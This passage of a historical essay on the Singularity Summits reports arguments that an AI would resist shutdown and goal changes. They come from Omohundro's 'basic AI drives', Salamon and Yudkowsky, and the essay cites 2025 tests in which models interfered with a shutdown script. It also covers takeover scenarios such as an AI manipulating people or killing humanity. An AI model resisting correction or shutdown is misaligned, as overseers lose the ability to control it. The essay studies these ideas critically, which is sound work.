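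Meanwhile, the hosts began giving most of the AI-risk talks themselves. Outsiders gave four of the five in 2007. After that, the Institute's staff gave five of the six, and Hanson, an outsider, gave the other.

### Yudkowsky on values, 2007

In "The Challenge of Friendly AI", Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks would have put into an AI. Bailey concluded that such a machine would have blocked modern civilisation, which abolished slavery and gave women rights. If the Greeks would have chosen the wrong values, people in 2007 probably would too, so permanently building today's moral rules into a machine is a bad plan.

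The example is a good argument against giving an AI a fixed list of rules, but it is less helpful on what to do instead. An AI whose values can change might develop better values than ours, or terrible ones, and its designers would need some way to tell which had happened. That could be hard, since an ancient Greek shown the modern world might well have thought our values were terrible.

### Salamon's four claims, 2009

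Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Institute's research staff, gave both the first and the last talk of 2009. A rough live transcript of the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, survives. She claimed that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save what we care about. She did not use Moore's law or any other curve of accelerating change. Wood (2009), in a summary he posted the same day under the same title, also noted that her claims did not depend on the details of the technology.

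To support the first claim, she compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever. She argued that the world is seldom arranged in the best way for an agent's goals, and that a smarter agent is better at finding an improved arrangement and a way to reach it. The agent doesn't need much physical power to start with. An AI that controlled only the pixels on a screen could persuade people to do physical work for it. Like Yudkowsky in 2006, she saw no reason to put humans near the top of the scale of intelligence. She quoted Vassar's remark that humans are "the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent", and argued that evolution had made us smarter only until we could develop culture, which then took over.

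The second claim depends on digital minds being easy to copy and edit. The first one would be hard to make, but researchers could then make more by copying a file. If an ordinary computer could run one, there might soon be billions. Researchers could also change a digital mind and test the result in minutes, whereas raising a child takes about 20 years. They could then keep the versions that were best at AI research, which would speed up the next round of changes.

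Salamon herself mentioned a case that weakens the argument for a sudden intelligence explosion, in which the first AI costs $1 million a day to run. A thousand copies would then cost $1 billion a day, so the explosion would not happen until hardware became cheaper or software improved. The argument therefore supports the claim that the explosion "may be sudden", but not much more.

Her third claim is the most alarming. A powerful AI would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and most ways of rearranging people kill them. She then answered some reasons for hope:

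- An AI might keep us as trading partners. But it could probably find a better use for our matter, or design better partners.
- It might ignore us, as we ignore ants. But people have left ants and other creatures less and less alone as they have learned to do more with the world.
- It might preserve our culture. But it could equally scrap that culture, as programmers scrap obsolete code.

Most of this rests on the claim that nearly all possible minds would not care about us. But engineers will test and sell systems that seem to do what people want, rather than choose a mind at random, so Salamon needed a further reason to think that these systems would also turn out badly. In the transcript, she says "would kill us" when she lists the claims and "could kill us" when she argues for this one. "Could" is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify working on the problem.

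On the fourth claim, she said that nobody has to predict every possible mind, only design one that reliably does what we want. She meant an AI that wants the right thing to begin with, not one locked in a cage. Such an AI would resist having its goals changed, just as a decent person would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But the designers have to get it right the first time. She suggested starting with moral psychology, theoretical computer science and the study of decisions. Khan found the end of the talk hurried, which may be why the remedies got so much less attention than the danger.

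### The back of the envelope

In her closing talk, "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters", Salamon complained that people choose their lives by habit and social role. For example, some spend four years at medical school because being a doctor seems important, without comparing salaries. She proposed writing down rough estimates and multiplying them instead.

The New Atlantis recorded two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion people affected. The reporter took the 7% to mean the chance of the world ending. On that reading, the expected loss is:

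0.07 × 7,000,000,000 = 490,000,000 lives

She then put a dollar value on the benefit. The reporter did not write down those steps, but an invented example shows how such a sum works. If a billion dollars of research cut the risk by one hundredth, from 7% to 6.93%, it would save 4.9 million lives on average, at about $200 each, which is extremely cheap. If the true risk is only 0.7%, the cost rises to about $2,000 a life, which is still cheap, so her conclusion does not depend much on the 7% figure.

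Nobody knew how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk from AI, or whether it might increase the risk by speeding up AI. One listener estimated in the LessWrong post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* that there was a 20% chance that intelligence is simple and AI arrives fast, and a 60% chance that intelligence is messy and AI arrives slowly. He thought that these two cases called for different actions, and that giving money to the Institute might do slight harm in the second.

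Salamon concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and the Institute. The New Atlantis called this "a very underwhelming end to the summit". Khan's entire comment was "Preach it girl!" Thinking hard is good advice whatever the numbers are, but justifying the request for money required the missing estimate.

### Yudkowsky on biases and open problems

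Yudkowsky's "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", also in 2009, was about why people judge catastrophes badly, a subject he had been working on for years. In a draft book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he reasoned that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, since even villains need somewhere to enjoy their profits, so the thing to worry about is error.

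One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more details. Each detail is another thing that could be false, so it can only lower the probability. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a 33% chance of happening. The New Atlantis objected that "plausible does not mean probable". This is a fair point about ordinary speech, but Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who identified the effect, asked people directly which statement was more probable, and many still picked the detailed one. The fallacy is a problem for forecasts of both paradise and doom, including any argument for AI risk that needs several steps to go a particular way.

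In 2010 he spoke on humanism and the future, and in 2011 he returned to AI with "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", a list of technical questions. Readers quoted several of them in the LessWrong discussion *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*. One concerned logical uncertainty, which arises when a machine with limited time is unsure about something that already follows from what it knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory has no good account of this. Another was how to get a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much somebody wants them, from a realistic model of how a human decides.

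A commenter replied that economists already infer preferences from choices. But their method needs the choices to be consistent, and real people's choices sometimes aren't. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, no set of scores for the three drinks can match those choices.

The same commenter saw no problem with a machine playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He said an ordinary maximiser would cooperate because it would expect the copy to do the same. Cooperation is the sensible result, but under one standard decision theory only the effects of a choice count, and the machine's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the machine should betray. Part of the work was to find a theory that gives the sensible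 answer for good reasons.

MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) highlighted another problem from an article by Muehlhauser: how to keep an AI's goals stable when its basic picture of the world changes. For instance, an AI told to protect people might come to describe the world purely in terms of particles, and would then need to work out which particles are the people. These questions are smaller and drier than Salamon's warning, but a mathematician could start working on them.

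Muehlhauser gave the last of the Institute's talks on AI risk, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", in 2012. The Institute's December newsletter described the peril much as Salamon had, with an AI displacing civilisation as a side effect of using up carbon, oxygen or space. It also linked to Muehlhauser's post on what people could do: technical or political work, research on strategy, or earning money to fund such work.

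### Armstrong on predicting AI, and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the final Summit that nobody was much good at predicting AGI. He and Kaj Sotala, one of the Institute's researchers, had used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, which the Institute's staff had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AGI. Few named a single year, so Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explained that he had read each one and assigned it a median date, which he admitted was somewhat subjective.

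Armstrong distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, like a Hollywood blockbuster, and past films show roughly how long the next will take. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, requires insight, and nobody can predict in the same way when someone will do it. Armstrong thought that many AGI forecasters confused the two. They calculated when computers would match the brain in speed or number of connections, which is grind, and then assumed that AGI would follow. Forecasters also lacked feedback, which matters most for expert judgement, because nobody had ever built an AGI.

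In Armstrong's data, typical predictions of when AI would arrive were easily 20 years apart, and experts were not converging. He found no real evidence for the "Maes-Garreau law", a joke that people predict AI just in time to save them from death. He did find evidence for another joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. About a third of the predictions were in that range, and the pattern held for predictions that had already failed.

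He begged the audience to increase their uncertainty in both directions. When someone asked for his own estimate, he gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive in 5 to 100 years, between 2017 and 2112, and people laughed. He was more definite about safety, and his argument there didn't depend on when AGI would arrive. He said many AGI designs could behave in unexpected and dangerous ways, so programmers should first convince moderate sceptics that theirs is safe.

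One of Armstrong's findings was a mistake. His graphs showed experts and non-experts making remarkably similar predictions. Four years later Katja Grace, using the same data, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) concluded that Armstrong had probably misread a column about how each prediction was made. That column labelled 62 of the 95 predictions "expert authority", exactly the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good and three others were therefore counted in both groups, since they had given reasons for some predictions but not for others.

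Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about his coding. He said the broader conclusion survived because it was still true that experts disagreed widely, many old predictions had failed, and psychology gave little reason to expect expertise in this field. He was right, since the original finding, even if true, would have shown only that experts and amateurs said similar things, and both could have been wrong.

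Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the kind of person who had made them, and Grace published the results:

| Group | Predicted AGI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but AGI researchers and futurists were much more likely than anyone else to expect AGI soon. The Summits had given both groups plenty of speaking time.

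## What were the three schools of singularity thought, and do they conflict?

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky tried to sort out what people meant by "singularity". Besides his talk on Friendly AI, he gave one that LessWrong lists as "Three Major Schools of Thought", and three weeks later he published the same division on the Institute's blog. The schools are accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each, Yudkowsky (2007) stated a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

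| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
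| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than human could design still smarter minds, which creates a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

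He argued that the three core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He found it "very annoying" when people mixed everything together into "Singularity paste". He thought a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, was even worse. This was the idea that some nerds somewhere expect an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen, and he blamed it on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article.

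A view needed premises and a conclusion to count as a school. An old transhumanist FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky rejected this definition because nothing followed from it.

The schools' core claims differ more than they appear to in the table. The event horizon school's claim includes a forecast that smarter-than-human minds are coming "shortly", while the intelligence explosion school's claim is only about what happens if they come. Someone who thinks such minds are 300 years away has to reject the first claim but can accept all of the second.

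### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

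Good also called the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil quotes the passage in his 2005 book but stops just before the condition. Yudkowsky does the same in a 2013 paper, which is odd because he had spent years working on how to meet that condition.

The condition does appear in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

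Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the only advocate of the event horizon, but Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three schools. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is the event horizon. His argument started from the steady improvement of computer hardware, which led him to predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He then argued that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent beings, which is Good's feedback loop. Vinge called superhuman intelligence the "essence" of the singularity in one place and the intellectual runaway its essence in another, but he gave unpredictability that label in neither.

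Yudkowsky also wrote that the event horizon was the original meaning of "singularity", since Vinge had coined the word. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers*, his talk at the 2012 Summit, Vinge (2012) recalled suggesting it on a panel in 1982. But his 1993 paper credits an earlier use to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation between them about ever-accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds. The oldest of these uses is therefore at least as close to accelerating change as to the event horizon.

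The press release for the first Summit used Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, which comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In it, he attributed the singularity to what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolution speeds up because it uses the results of each stage to produce the next. DNA made brains possible, brains produced technology, and technology continues the process faster than biology could.

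According to his law, the pace at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade. He also held that the power of information technology doubles about every year, and that this rate is itself increasing because technology attracts more investment as it gets cheaper. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

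A single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expected another to take over. In *celebrating*, a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) called Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) the fifth method of making computers exponentially better, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He thought three-dimensional computing would come next. Hofstadter's S-curve may therefore fit each technology, and the disagreement is about whether there will always be another one.

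Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right if the rate doubles every decade, which makes it 1,024 times higher after a century. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about 20,000 years, while treating the growth as continuous gives about 15,000.

Kurzweil's unit of progress is more of a problem. He measured progress by the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and combined fifteen lists of events to show that he had not picked them to suit himself. The lists agree quite well, but they could all share the same bias because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

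### Where the strong claims collide

Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who uses Moore's law to make predictions about 2099. If superhuman AI arrives before then, the forecast contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that nothing past that point can be predicted. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, because progress driven by minds that run on transistors should be faster than a curve fitted to progress driven by human brains.

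The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not discuss this remaining pair. Anyone who says that the first smarter-than-human minds will rapidly lead to superintelligence, limited only by physics, is predicting what happens beyond the horizon.

These conflicts all concern the period after the first smarter-than-human mind. Someone can consistently use a smooth curve to date that mind, expect some sort of runaway, and decline to predict the results, which is more or less what Vinge did in 1993. Kurzweil can't avoid the conflicts this way, because he also made predictions about the period afterward. He predicted that by 2100 the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human's. He knew that some people thought nobody could describe life after the singularity, and said that this was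 exactly what he wanted to ask about.

I think the event horizon's strong claim is the hardest to defend.

 

Yudkowsky illustrated the claim of unpredictability with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to predict each of its moves, but a weak player who knows the machine's goal can still predict that it will win. Salamon's 2009 talk relied on predictions of outcomes like this one. The Institute needed the strong claim to be false, because nobody can design an AI to be Friendly if its behaviour is absolutely unpredictable.

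Vinge sometimes put this more weakly. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his slides for an earlier conference, he wrote only that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge 2005). In 2012 he told the Summit that the future would be unintelligible even if a friend could visit it and report back. But he then went through several routes to superhuman intelligence and said there was a good chance that humans working together over the Internet would reach it first.

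He also recalled an objection to his own view. After the 1982 panel, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that the change would not be unintelligible to everyone, because people who enhanced their own minds in step with the hardware would find it smooth. "And I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Kurzweil similarly expected the singularity to look like a break in history only to people who had not enhanced themselves. On this view, the horizon is real, but its position depends on whether the observer has been enhanced.

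Safety depends a good deal on which strong claim is right. In the 2005 slides, Vinge put Kurzweil under soft takeoff and wrote that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in the soft case but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about the hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

### A worked example

A little mathematics shows how much depends on the feedback. Let I be the intelligence of some system, which starts at 1, and let t be the time in years. Suppose that

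dI/dt = 0.1·I

The left-hand side is the speed at which I grows, so this system always improves at a rate of 10% a year. The solution is I = e^(0.1t), which comes to about 2.7 after ten years. Now suppose that the speed depends on the square of I:

dI/dt = 0.1·I²

The solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). At year ten this means dividing by zero, so I has no finite value.

| Year | Growth of 0.1·I | Growth of 0.1·I² |
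|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | No finite value |

The equations differ in how the percentage rate of growth changes as the system gets smarter. With 0.1·I, the rate stays at 10%, and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With 0.1·I², the rate doubles each time the system becomes twice as smart. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

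Any power of I above 1 eventually gives an infinite value, but a power of 1.01 takes 1,000 years to do so. An equation can therefore contain a mathematical singularity and still describe a very soft takeoff.

Neither equation is evidence about real AI. The 0.1 and the powers are invented, and the variable I has no unit, so it isn't clear what being 2.7 times as intelligent would mean. The equations also leave out slow experiments and chip shortages. An infinite result only shows that an equation no longer applies, and none of the three schools depends on one. Yudkowsky's explosion stops at physical limits, Vinge's slides describe a place where nothing has to become infinite, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large".

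Kurzweil explained the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x, which goes to infinity at a finite point, as the solution to the I² equation does. But exponential growth, even with a rising exponent, is finite at every date, so his own law doesn't imply a particular year for the singularity. He put it shortly before the middle of the century because he judged that change would be extreme by then.

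According to Bailey, Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, pointed out at the 2007 Summit that world GDP had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, with no sign of acceleration. A steady percentage is still exponential growth, as in the first equation. Norvig's figures are evidence against a rising percentage, which Kurzweil claimed mainly for information technology.

The first equation doesn't belong quite so neatly to Kurzweil, or the second to Yudkowsky, because an explosion can also be exponential. If each improvement triggers 1.1 more, and each round takes the same time, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Such an explosion would still break Kurzweil's curve because its rounds would be much shorter, with machines completing them at the speed of transistors.

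In an intelligence explosion, the length of each round of improvement can matter as much as the number of improvements in it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, but the reaction took about two minutes to double because a few of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

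Yudkowsky used the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction to distinguish three outcomes, though he said he did not mean it as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more computing power, and the process peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of an already growing world economy. An "intelligence explosion" needs each gain to produce a considerably larger one in short rounds, as might happen if an AI rewrote its own software without waiting for new chip factories.

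Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. The two had debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. By 2013 Yudkowsky was calling the size of the returns an open problem, and he quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Yudkowsky had been more confident in a five-minute introduction he wrote for another small conference in 2007. In it he compared intelligence to a pen balanced on its end and claimed that "if you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates", which does not happen in a fizzle.

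### Kurzweil's feedback loop, and speakers outside the schools

Kurzweil could fairly object that his theory already included self-improving intelligence. In his 2005 book, he imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and thinking 1,000 times faster. He wrote that they would, among other things, develop technology to make themselves even more intelligent. Once scientists were a million times smarter and faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. His scientists differ from Good's machine mainly in being enhanced humans.

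This makes Kurzweil harder to place, but the conflict remains. A century of progress an hour is about 877,000 years of progress a year. If the rate of progress doubles every decade from its level in 2000, it will reach that speed just before 2200. Kurzweil gave no date for his million-fold scientists, but he expected vastly greater increases in intelligence by 2100. He might have replied that the slower curve measures changes of technical approach and the faster one measures computing power, but feedback from smarter scientists should then bend the slower curve upwards, as Yudkowsky said it would.

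Several other speakers in 2007 don't fit the scheme. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to protect itself and acquire resources, which could be true however fast it improved. Hughes was mostly interested in policy and suggested that governments might have to control superhuman machines as they control nuclear weapons. Peter Voss, who ran the company Adaptive A.I., expected AI in less than ten years and talked about its benefits, such as the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working on ageing around the clock.

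The three schools are theories of how fast things will change and how far ahead people can predict. None of them covers whether the result will be good, which was the Institute's main concern, so someone could fully accept the intelligence explosion and still be as optimistic as Voss.

### A useful way to disagree with Kurzweil

The division also let people at the Institute and its friends agree with Kurzweil that the subject was important without having to defend his graphs. This became useful when he was mocked again after announcing Singularity University. According to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov responded that the term had three competing meanings and said he was closer to the two that weren't Kurzweil's. In Futurismic's view, Kurzweil's "quasi-religious presentation style" made his school, accelerating change, the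 easiest to attack.

People were arguing about the differences between the schools before the Institute existed, so it would be unfair to conclude that Yudkowsky invented them to protect it. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records a September 1998 exchange on a transhumanist mailing list. Hal Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans, and Vinge, Hanson and Yudkowsky all joined in. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also treats Kurzweil's view as one of three "interesting theses" and is scornful only of apocalyptism. Most likely he drew the distinction sincerely and it was also convenient for the Institute.

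It does seem to have helped the intelligence explosion school win among the Institute's supporters. Yudkowsky listed accelerating change first and the intelligence explosion last. The *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned guide to Friendly AI, reversed the order, and LessWrong describes the intelligence explosion as the meaning of "singularity" that the site broadly focuses on.

### Did the audience notice?

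At least one reporter, Bailey, explained all three schools. Writing in *Reason* two days after the 2007 Summit, he named Vinge, Kurzweil and Good, and quoted Yudkowsky's summary: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." Bailey said the schools varied "on details", but didn't mention that their strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky may have left this out of his talk and included it only in the essay. Earlier in the article, Bailey had described the Institute's goal as making sure that the AI "spawned by exponentially accelerating information technology" would be friendly. This mixes the schools slightly, because it makes Kurzweil's accelerating change the cause of the AI that Yudkowsky worried about.

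The distinction spread further on blogs than in Summit talks. Later audiences still heard single definitions, and in 2012 the moderator introduced Vinge using only the event horizon definition. The science writer John Horgan eventually separated Yudkowsky from the better-known futurists, writing in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky "is no one's follower". The word "singularity" kept acquiring meanings, which became one of the reasons for selling the Summit.

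### Measuring the feedback

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion driven by AI that improves software, one that also needs AI to design better chips, and one that also needs robots to build the chip factories. Software has the shortest rounds of improvement, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a factory takes years. Progress accelerates if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress might or might not accelerate. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design and 90% with chip production as well. They keep Yudkowsky's 2007 threshold and his distinction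 between an intelligence explosion and a general speed-up. Like Kurzweil, they use the history of computer hardware, but to estimate the strength of the feedback rather than to date the arrival of AI. The strong form of the event horizon is absent from their work, which estimates how far each explosion could run before reaching physical limits and which countries would gain power from it.

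## What did AI researchers, neuroscientists and philosophers present?

Many guests ignored the three schools and talked about their own work. Stephen Omohundro's 2007 talk, on how a machine that can rewrite itself would behave, probably influenced later thinking about AI risk more than any other guest talk. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build such a machine.

### Why a chess machine might want a spaceship

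Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that self-improvement would push all self-improving machines in the same direction, even though such a machine looks impossible to predict. Someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. Anything a machine does uses space, time, matter and energy. He called behavior that uses these resources for no benefit, by the machine's own standards, a "vulnerability".

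Omohundro gave the example of a person whose preferences among Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley are circular, and who will therefore keep driving between them forever. Other vulnerabilities involve risk, as when a gambler accepts bets that together lose money wherever the roulette ball lands. Evolution removes such faults only in situations that animals encounter. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. He said a self-improving machine would look for its faults in advance and fix them.

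He then used a theorem adapted from economics to argue that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must act as if it had a utility function and always chose the action with the highest expected score. In an invented example, a chess machine scores each future by the number of games it wins. It will win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any, so its expected score is 900. If it could remove that risk by giving up five wins, its expected score would rise to 995, so it would resist being switched off even though nobody had programmed it to.

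Omohundro derived four "drives" from this, which he expected in machines with almost any goal:

- The efficiency drive is to get more out of the same resources. In designing a body, if a slightly bigger heart would help more than slightly bigger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space until the two gains are equal. A machine would divide up its memory in the same way.
- The self-preservation drive covers the machine's goal as well as its hardware. A machine with a new goal would act badly by its present standards, so it would lock copies of its utility function in safe places.
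- The acquisition drive is to get more resources, and Omohundro thought most of the frightening scenarios came from it. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he said, because most of the matter and energy is in space.
- The creativity drive is to find new ways of reaching the goal. He hoped that something like music or love might come out of it.

He feared that the first three drives alone might produce an AI that behaved like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". Designers could give a machine goals that oppose a drive, but the machine would be worse off for following them. He therefore thought the choice of utility function was the critical issue, and wanted non-technologists to help choose it. This was one reason he gave for liking the conference.

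Omohundro set out the full argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and followed it with a more direct version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He presented the second paper at the first AGI conference, in Memphis on 3 March 2008, according to his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with the chess robot and claims that, without special precautions, it would resist its owner's attempts to turn it off and would break into other machines to copy itself. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also wants money for chess books and tutors, and might rob a bank to get it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, but that people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

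Omohundro's conclusion, however, applies only to machines that can model their own situation and have long-term goals. Chess programs had beaten the best humans for years without defending themselves, because they analyze only the board and have no information about off switches. The theorem also doesn't specify what a machine's utility function covers, and a function that covers only the current game gives the machine no reason to secure electricity for the next year.

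Nick Bostrom generalised Omohundro's idea in 2012, and philosophers and AI researchers now call it instrumental convergence. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some of OpenAI's models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. This is roughly what Omohundro predicted, though the models may simply have learned in training that finishing earns a reward.

### Norvig's search for breakthroughs

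Peter Norvig of Google opened the second day of the 2007 summit (Farber, 2007, *Google co-evolving with the Web*). Norvig was used to predicting improvements of 1% or 2%, and he wanted evidence that something much larger was coming. He searched Google Scholar for papers containing "AI" and "unlike previous", and found that the claims of novelty had looked much the same since 1968. He concluded that AI was not on the verge of a major discovery, according to an attendee's post, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007).

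The test was clever but weak, because researchers in every decade want their work to sound new, so the phrase can't distinguish a real breakthrough from an ordinary paper. The wording of earlier papers gave no warning of AlexNet, a neural network that beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning. Norvig partly admitted the problem in an interview about the Institute and its Summit, reposted on the blog page *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems* (2008). He compared himself to someone watching a seismograph that showed no signals yet, and added that earthquakes sometimes come by surprise.

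He listed six things AGI would need. The first was probabilistic first-order logic, a language for stating general facts about objects and how likely those facts are to be true. The second was a way to represent the world, and solve problems, at several levels of detail. The other four were that the system had to learn both of these, and do so from lots of data, continuously as the data came in, and efficiently. He was right about the need for lots of data, but the large language models of the 2020s don't use an explicit logic of this kind, and most of them learn in long, separate training runs rather than continuously.

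In the interview he also discussed Friendly AI. At NASA he had worked on proving that programs have certain properties, such as never deadlocking (reaching a state where each part is waiting for another). He said the same technique might prove that an AI will never be unfriendly, but somebody would first have to define "friendly", which is much harder than defining a deadlock.

Norvig said he had come because scientists have a duty to think about the effects of their work, however unlikely or distant the singularity might be, and because he wanted to see his friends. He expected a soft takeoff then and still did in a later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, where he predicted that there would be no moment when people say AGI has arrived. In 2023 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a colleague at Google, argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived in the most important respects.

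### How Watson chose an answer

IBM's David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson, spoke in 2011, eight months after its victory on *Jeopardy!* His team had explained its method the year before in an article called *Building Watson*. The machine handled each clue in five steps:

1. It worked out what kind of thing the clue asked for, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched its stored documents and produced up to several hundred possible answers.
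3. It looked for evidence about each one, and many separate programs scored that evidence. One might check dates, while another compared the wording of a passage with the wording of the clue.
4. It combined the scores into a single probability for each answer, using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers.
5. It pressed the buzzer only if the best probability was high enough.

No single program had to be reliable, as long as the weights reflected how far to trust each one. The method could still produce strange mistakes. In the final round of the first game, where contestants had to answer, the category was US cities and Watson answered Toronto. It had learned that *Jeopardy!* categories are often a poor guide to the answer, so it gave this one little weight. It estimated that its answer was probably wrong and bet only $947.

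Ferrucci's second talk, with his IBM colleague Dan Cerutti, was about commercialising Watson. The effort went badly in medicine, where IBM had placed its greatest hopes, and in 2022 the company agreed to sell much of its health data business. Large language models have since overtaken Watson's approach, because a single trained network can now do the work of many hand-built parts. Ferrucci left IBM in 2012 and later founded Elemental Cognition, a company that combines language models with explicit reasoning.

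### An ideal agent, and a test for every other one

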